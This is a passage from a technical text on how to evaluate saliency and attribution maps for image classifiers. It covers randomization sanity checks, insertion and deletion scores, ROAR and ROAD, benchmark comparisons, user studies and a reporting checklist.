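Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the first test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A network with random weights has learned nothing about dogs or cars. If its map looks the same as the trained network's map, the map can't be showing what the trained network learned. There are two versions:

- **Cascading:** randomise the last layer, then the last two, and so on down to the first, making a new map each time.
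- **Independent:** randomise a single layer and leave all the others as they were.

Guided Backprop maps barely changed, while plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed clearly.

Fong and colleagues ran both versions on extremal masks for VGG16, using the hybrid search and photographs of a junco (a small bird), corn and an Irish terrier. VGG16 has five blocks of convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. In the cascading version, randomising only the fully connected layers left the masks on the object. The masks began to look random once the randomisation reached the fifth or fourth convolutional block.

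This is less worrying than it sounds, because a mask on the object was also a reasonable explanation of the partly randomised network's output. After each randomisation, the search looked for a mask to explain whichever output was largest. That output was a random mixture of features from the last convolutional layer, which still responded to objects.

The evidence, though, is only three images judged by eye. A better check would measure the overlap between the old and new masks, as in the earlier comparison of SEAMS masks. Two unrelated masks have an overlap of about 0.11 if each keeps 20% of the image, and about 0.03 if each keeps 5%. Real masks tend to lie near the centre, so masks from two different photographs give a fairer baseline than these figures.

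Trędowicz and colleagues measured the overlap for SEAMS, whose masks can look like the output of an edge detector. They randomised every weight at once and compared the masks for 100 images. The overlap averaged 0.042, compared with about 0.6 for repeated runs on a trained network. The correlation between the masks, 0.28, is harder to interpret because masks from two different trained networks correlated at only 0.27 to 0.33. Some of this agreement probably comes from the photograph rather than anything a network has learned.

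Passing the randomization test is weak evidence for a map. Pure noise passes easily because it is different every time, and *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) shows that uninformative maps can get high scores. The paper also shows that channels with large activations tend to keep a strong influence on the output when the layers above them are randomized, so even a perfect map should change only to a limited extent, as the extremal masks did.

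A failed test can also be misleading. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that some of the original results reflect the choice of task more than the methods. For example, if a photograph shows one bright object on a plain background, the output of a random network will also depend mostly on the object, because little else in the image varies. A good method might then produce similar maps for the trained and random networks.

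Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two fixes in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One averages over several noisy samples before comparing the maps, to reduce the effect of noise in them. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, which avoids having to choose a similarity measure. The second fix doesn't suit extremal masks. A nearly binary mask with a fixed area has almost the same distribution of values wherever it lies, so a complexity measure based on those values can hardly change.

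The test works best as a filter. If randomising every weight in the model leaves a map largely unchanged, that needs an explanation before anyone uses the map. But one method isn't better than another just because its maps change more.

### Insertion and deletion curves

The next test checks the ranking of the pixels. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define the two scores introduced with RISE as plain averages. For an image with N pixels:

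- deletion score = average class probability after removing the top 1, 2, …, N pixels
- insertion score = average class probability after adding the top 1, 2, …, N pixels to an empty image

The empty image can be black, the average colour or a blurred copy. A low deletion score and a high insertion score are good.

The earlier example f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5·x₃ at (1, 1, 0.4) gives a four-step curve if we add a fourth feature, x₄, that the function ignores. The score on the intact input is 1.2.

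| Order of importance | Score after removing 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | **0.35** | 1.10 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄ | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | **1.15** |
| x₃, x₁, x₂, x₄ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| x₃, x₄, x₁, x₂ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The first row, which is the order Integrated Gradients gives, has the best possible deletion score, and the second row has the best possible insertion score. No order achieves both, because deletion requires removing both members of the redundant pair early, while insertion requires only one of them.

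Occlusion gives x₃ a value of 0.2 and the other three features 0. The last two rows are therefore both consistent with this map, and the deletion score is 0.50 or 0.75 depending on how the program breaks the tie. Ties matter even more for masks, whose values are mostly 0 or 1.

Both scores also depend on the fill, and the unfamiliar-image objection to occlusion and RISE applies to them too.

Another problem is that a method can be optimized for the test itself. Schinagl and colleagues train a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. The main obstacle is that these scores depend on the order of a map's values, which a slight change in the values usually doesn't affect, so exact sorting gives no gradient. They replace it with a smooth approximation. During training they also rank whole regions and vary the grid, partly to prevent pixel-level shortcuts. Good scores for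 such a method show that the training worked, and independent evidence has to come from a different test.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate lost evidence from unfamiliar images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), works as follows:

1. Make a map for every training and test image.
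2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with a constant colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat with other shares.

The new network was trained on many images with missing pixels, so the unfamiliar look of such images should no longer lower its accuracy. If accuracy still drops sharply, the missing pixels carried information about the class.

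Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad needs far more computation than the single gradient it averages but did no better, possibly because positive and negative slopes cancel, as described earlier. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat the random ranking. This is a good reason not to judge SmoothGrad by how clean its maps look.

However, ROAR measures how much information about the class the pixels carry in the dataset, which can differ from what most people want to know, namely what the original network used. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier relies on the ruler in the image, and a map correctly marks the ruler. After the rulers are removed, the retrained network learns to use the mole and its accuracy may barely fall, so the correct map gets a poor score.

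The shape of the removed area can reveal the class, since a car-shaped grey patch still shows that the image contained a car. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, because each combination of method and share of pixels removed requires training a new network.

### Filling removed pixels from their neighbours

ROAD (Remove and Debias) avoids the retraining. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. ROAD estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours by linear interpolation and adds a little noise. It then runs the original network on the filled image, which has no sharp grey patches and makes the outline of the removed area harder to see.

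However, interpolation can restore what the test was supposed to remove, as it did for the scattered random pixels in the SEAMS experiment described earlier. Trędowicz and colleagues kept 10% of the pixels and measured the probability that a small vision transformer gave the correct class. It was 51.6% for random pixels, 28.3% for pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients and 13.5% for a box in the centre of the image. With 20% of the pixels kept, Integrated Gradients did better than random pixels, at 74.9% against 66.1%.

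A ROAD score for a small share of pixels partly measures how widely those pixels are spread. Anyone using the test should also report scores for random pixels and a centre box as controls.

### Why the order of the methods changes

Trędowicz and colleagues compared ten methods on a larger vision transformer, ViT-B/16, using only images that it classified correctly. Their deletion test removes the *least* important pixels first, up to 90% of the image, and fills them with the average colour, so a high score is good, unlike in the usual deletion test. The other three columns use the ROAD fill. LeGrad uses gradients with respect to a transformer's attention scores.

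| Method | Least important removed first (higher is better) | 10% kept (higher is better) | 20% kept (higher is better) | Most important removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 40.2 | 14.3 | 38.8 | 52.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.0 | 51.0 | 75.3 | 51.2 |
| Extremal perturbation | 55.7 | 23.7 | 47.7 | 44.4 |
| LeGrad | 56.4 | 26.0 | 53.4 | **23.2** |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 | 42.8 | 67.5 | 27.4 |
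| DAVE | 61.9 | 56.4 | 70.7 | 64.7 |
| SEAMS | **68.1** | **74.2** | **80.2** | 39.7 |

Extremal perturbation is slightly ahead of Integrated Gradients in the first column but 27 points behind it when 10% of the pixels are kept. DAVE is second in the first two columns and last in the fourth.

Changing the fill explains part of this. Trędowicz and colleagues also removed the least important pixels first with the ROAD fill, over almost the same range as in the first column. Integrated Gradients then scored 83.1, the best of any method, and extremal perturbation scored 70.4. Each method's ranking of the pixels was the same in both tests. Interpolation can rebuild much of the picture from the scattered pixels that Integrated Gradients highlights, but an extremal mask is a compact region, which leaves large areas with no nearby pixels to interpolate from.

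Removing the most important pixels first reverses the effect. Interpolation can easily repair the scattered holes left by Integrated Gradients, so the probability stays high, but it can't restore a whole missing head. This probably helps explain why extremal perturbation does better in that column.

Integrated Gradients also benefits from its signed values. Its lowest-ranked pixels have the most negative values, so removing them first can remove evidence against the class. Trędowicz and colleagues observed that the class probability can then rise above its value for the intact image.

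SEAMS searches for pixels that preserve the model's output, and it does best when the test keeps the top pixels. iGOS++, which optimises for both preservation and deletion, does better than SEAMS when the test removes those pixels. A comparison that reports only one of these tests therefore favours methods that optimise for what that test measures.

#### Why a good mask can be a poor ranking

A nearly binary mask separates the selected pixels from the rest but hardly ranks the pixels within either group. A fully optimised SEAMS mask for ViT-B/16 selects about 1.5% of the image, or roughly 750 pixels. A test that keeps 10% of the image needs 5,018 pixels, so the other 4,270 or so must come from pixels whose mask values are all close to 0 and whose order may be almost arbitrary.

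This explains an odd result. Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 images with shorter searches:

| Steps | Seconds per image | Least important removed first | 10% kept | 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9 | 64.9 | 79.6 | 83.4 |
| 200 | 20.0 | 68.5 | 79.6 | 82.7 |
| 500 | 49.4 | 68.3 | 73.1 | 80.1 |

With 10% of the pixels kept, the masks scored higher after 50 steps than after 500. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels. After 50 steps, many pixels still have intermediate values, which can be used to rank the rest of the 10%. The longer search may have been better at finding a small set of sufficient pixels, even though it scored worse.

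The mismatch also affects extremal perturbations. A mask for a fixed area doesn't rank the pixels inside or outside it, so when the test keeps 10% of the image, it isn't clear which pixels to add to a 5% mask or which half of a 20% mask to keep. Adding up masks for several areas gives a coarse ranking, but it would be fairer to run the search at the same area that the test keeps.

The main comparison also needs caution because SEAMS took the median of three masks per image and its designers ran the tests. With 10% kept, the standard deviation across images was 24 points for SEAMS and 35 for Integrated Gradients, so the average is a poor guide to which map to trust for a particular photograph.

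The ranking doesn't carry over to other models and images either. SmoothGrad came last on ViT-B/16 when the least important pixels were removed first. It came second of six methods in the same kind of test on a convolutional network that classified photographs of premature babies' retinas. It scored 62.8 there and SEAMS scored 65.9, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Benchmarks on other networks

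*Extremal Contours* compares the 2019 method with its own single outline on 100 ImageNet images, using ResNet-50 and DINO, a vision transformer trained without class labels. The first measure below is the share of the map's total value inside the annotated object. The second is a faithfulness score, which measures whether changing highly ranked pixels affects the output more.

| Method | ResNet-50, share inside object | ResNet-50, faithfulness | DINO, share inside object | DINO, faithfulness |
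|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.632 | 0.070 | 0.637 | −0.016 |
| Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 0.626 | 0.090 | 0.584 | 0.014 |
| Extremal perturbation | **0.806** | **0.091** | 0.758 | −0.052 |
| Single outline | 0.779 | 0.050 | **0.814** | **0.045** |

Extremal perturbation leads in every measure on ResNet-50, including those not shown here. On DINO it has the lowest faithfulness score, although it still does best at placing top-ranked pixels inside the object. With both networks, the single outline puts more of its value inside the object than extremal perturbation does on 100 COCO images. The outline is also best at placing the top-ranked pixels on COCO objects with ResNet-50, but with DINO it scores 0.481 and Integrated Gradients 0.492, although *Extremal Contours* describes its method as consistently best.

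The average faithfulness scores in Nishankar and colleagues' August 2026 benchmark of 13 methods are so close to zero that they may mean very little. The benchmark, which did not include extremal perturbations, used a common measure called faithfulness correlation. For each image, the test alters 20 random sets of 224 features and checks whether altering sets with more total importance changes the output more. The average correlations for different methods and networks ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, while the results for individual images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25.

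That spread is about what chance would produce. The correlation between two unrelated quantities measured 20 times has a standard deviation of 1/√19, or 0.23. Averaging over 1,000 images reduces this noise to less than 0.01, so some of the differences in the averages are probably real, but different methods do better on different networks. A statistical test across the eight networks found no evidence that any method was consistently better (p = 0.57). If *Extremal Contours* used similar settings, its averages over 100 images would have a standard error of about 0.02. The gap between 0.091 and 0.090 would then be too small to be meaningful, and only the largest differences on DINO would be worth considering.

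Nishankar and colleagues also measured how well rankings transfer between networks. They ranked the methods on each network by the pointing game and calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of networks. The average was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Grad-CAM pointed inside the object's box for 98% of images on ResNet-50 but only 55% on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer whose form of attention takes less computation. A random point would have landed inside the box 61% of the time.

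The pointing game is easy when a box covers most of the picture, as the high success rate of a random point shows. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of each map's value inside the object's exact outline. A uniform map would score 0.18. On the three networks where Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing score, it scored only 0.51 to 0.60 on this measure. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Several methods that score very well in the pointing game thus put nearly half of their value outside the object.

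Using many measures doesn't resolve the disagreement. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues, 2026) used 24 measures to rank 13 methods on a network that predicts from scans whether a patient's cancer will return. The plain gradient's average rank, where 1 is best, was 4.7 for agreement with the tumour's position but 8.4 for faithfulness. Integrated Gradients ranked well on both, at 2.2 and 4.7, but came last for stability under small changes to the scan, at 10.4.

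Even the ten measures of faithfulness disagreed with one another. Each method's ranks across them had a standard deviation between 3.5 and 5.0, while ranks drawn at random from 1 to 13 would have a standard deviation of 3.7. Averaging the ranks hides that the measures test different things, even though the average looks more objective than any single measure. It's more informative to choose one or two tests that match the intended use and report them separately.

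### Do maps help people?

A map that reflects the network may still not help the person reading it. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this by showing participants a photograph, the label ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, then asking them whether the label was right.

The researchers divided the participants into groups. One group saw nothing more, and the others saw one of the following:

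- a Grad-CAM map
- an extremal perturbation map, combining masks for four areas as in the pointing game
- a map from a program that finds the most prominent object without consulting the classifier
- the three most similar training images from the predicted class

The third kind of map is a control. If people do equally well with it, a heatmap may help only by drawing attention to the object. Nguyen and colleagues had also planned to test the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but dropped them after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

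The main study had 161 participants for ImageNet and 159 for Stanford Dogs, a set of 120 dog breeds. They were ordinary internet users, with at least 30 in each group, and each answered 30 scored questions. The network had classified a third of the images correctly and a third incorrectly. The remaining third were adversarial images, which it also misclassified. These are the average percentages of correct decisions:

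| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4 | **61.7** |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Most prominent object | 72.1 | **61.7** |
| Three similar training images | **76.1** | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, none of the heatmaps differed significantly from the others, including the prominent-object map, which ignored the classifier. People who saw similar training images did significantly better than people who saw Grad-CAM or the prominent-object map. On the dog images, people who saw extremal perturbations or similar images did significantly worse than people who saw no explanation.

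The label was wrong for two thirds of the images, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. Every group scored below that baseline on the dogs.

The likely reason is that explanations made people more willing to accept the network's labels. For the dog photographs without adversarial changes, where half of the labels were correct, people accepted 66.7% of the labels without an explanation and 73.3% with an extremal perturbation map. They caught 41.7% of the network's mistakes without an explanation and 32.5% with the map. A heatmap on a dog's head shows that the network used that part of the image, but it doesn't help a person who can't tell the two breeds apart.

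Agreeing with the network more often does less harm when it is usually right. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the ordinary ImageNet results to match how often easy, difficult and misclassified images occur in practice. An automatic rule that accepted a label whenever the confidence was at least 0.55 was correct 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence reached 84.8%, and people with a heatmap reached up to 88.8%. On the dog images, people with a heatmap scored below the automatic rule's 81.1%, while people shown similar images reached 82.9%.

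Pointing game scores did not predict which maps helped people. For correctly classified images, the correlation between a map's score and people's accuracy was 0.21 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and close to zero in the other cases. The map's overlap with the object's bounding box predicted accuracy no better. The correct answer for all these images was "yes", so this comparison doesn't show whether well-placed maps help people spot the model's mistakes.

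Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who saw similar training images averaged 76.7%. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few people, but expertise did not obviously make the heatmaps more useful.

In most later experiments, the benefit depended on the task. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested 1,150 people in three realistic situations, and the usefulness of each method varied widely from one situation to another. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) found that visual explanations increased people's trust even when the prediction was wrong, and did not help them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

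These results are consistent with the husky and wolf experiment, in which LIME's explanations helped students notice that a classifier relied on snow. A person can notice a suspicious cue across several images if the map marks it and they recognise it, but judging whether one label is correct requires knowledge about the object that a map can't supply. A user study should therefore give participants the task the map is meant to support, such as finding a ruler that a classifier relies on, and include a control map that doesn't depend on the classifier.

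### What to report with a map

A published map should come with:

- the network, the class and the score, including whether it is a logit or a probability
- the method and its settings, with the software version and the number of samples or steps
- the fill or baseline, and the result with at least one alternative
- for a mask, whether the search preserved or deleted evidence, the true area inside the image, the target score, and the scores of the intact, masked and fully filled images
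- how the display treats signs, colour channels and extreme values
- the agreement between repeated runs, and between the trained network and a fully randomised one
- a removal test that matches the intended use, with its direction and fill, and with random pixels and a centre box as controls
- how the authors chose the images they show, and how many others they looked at
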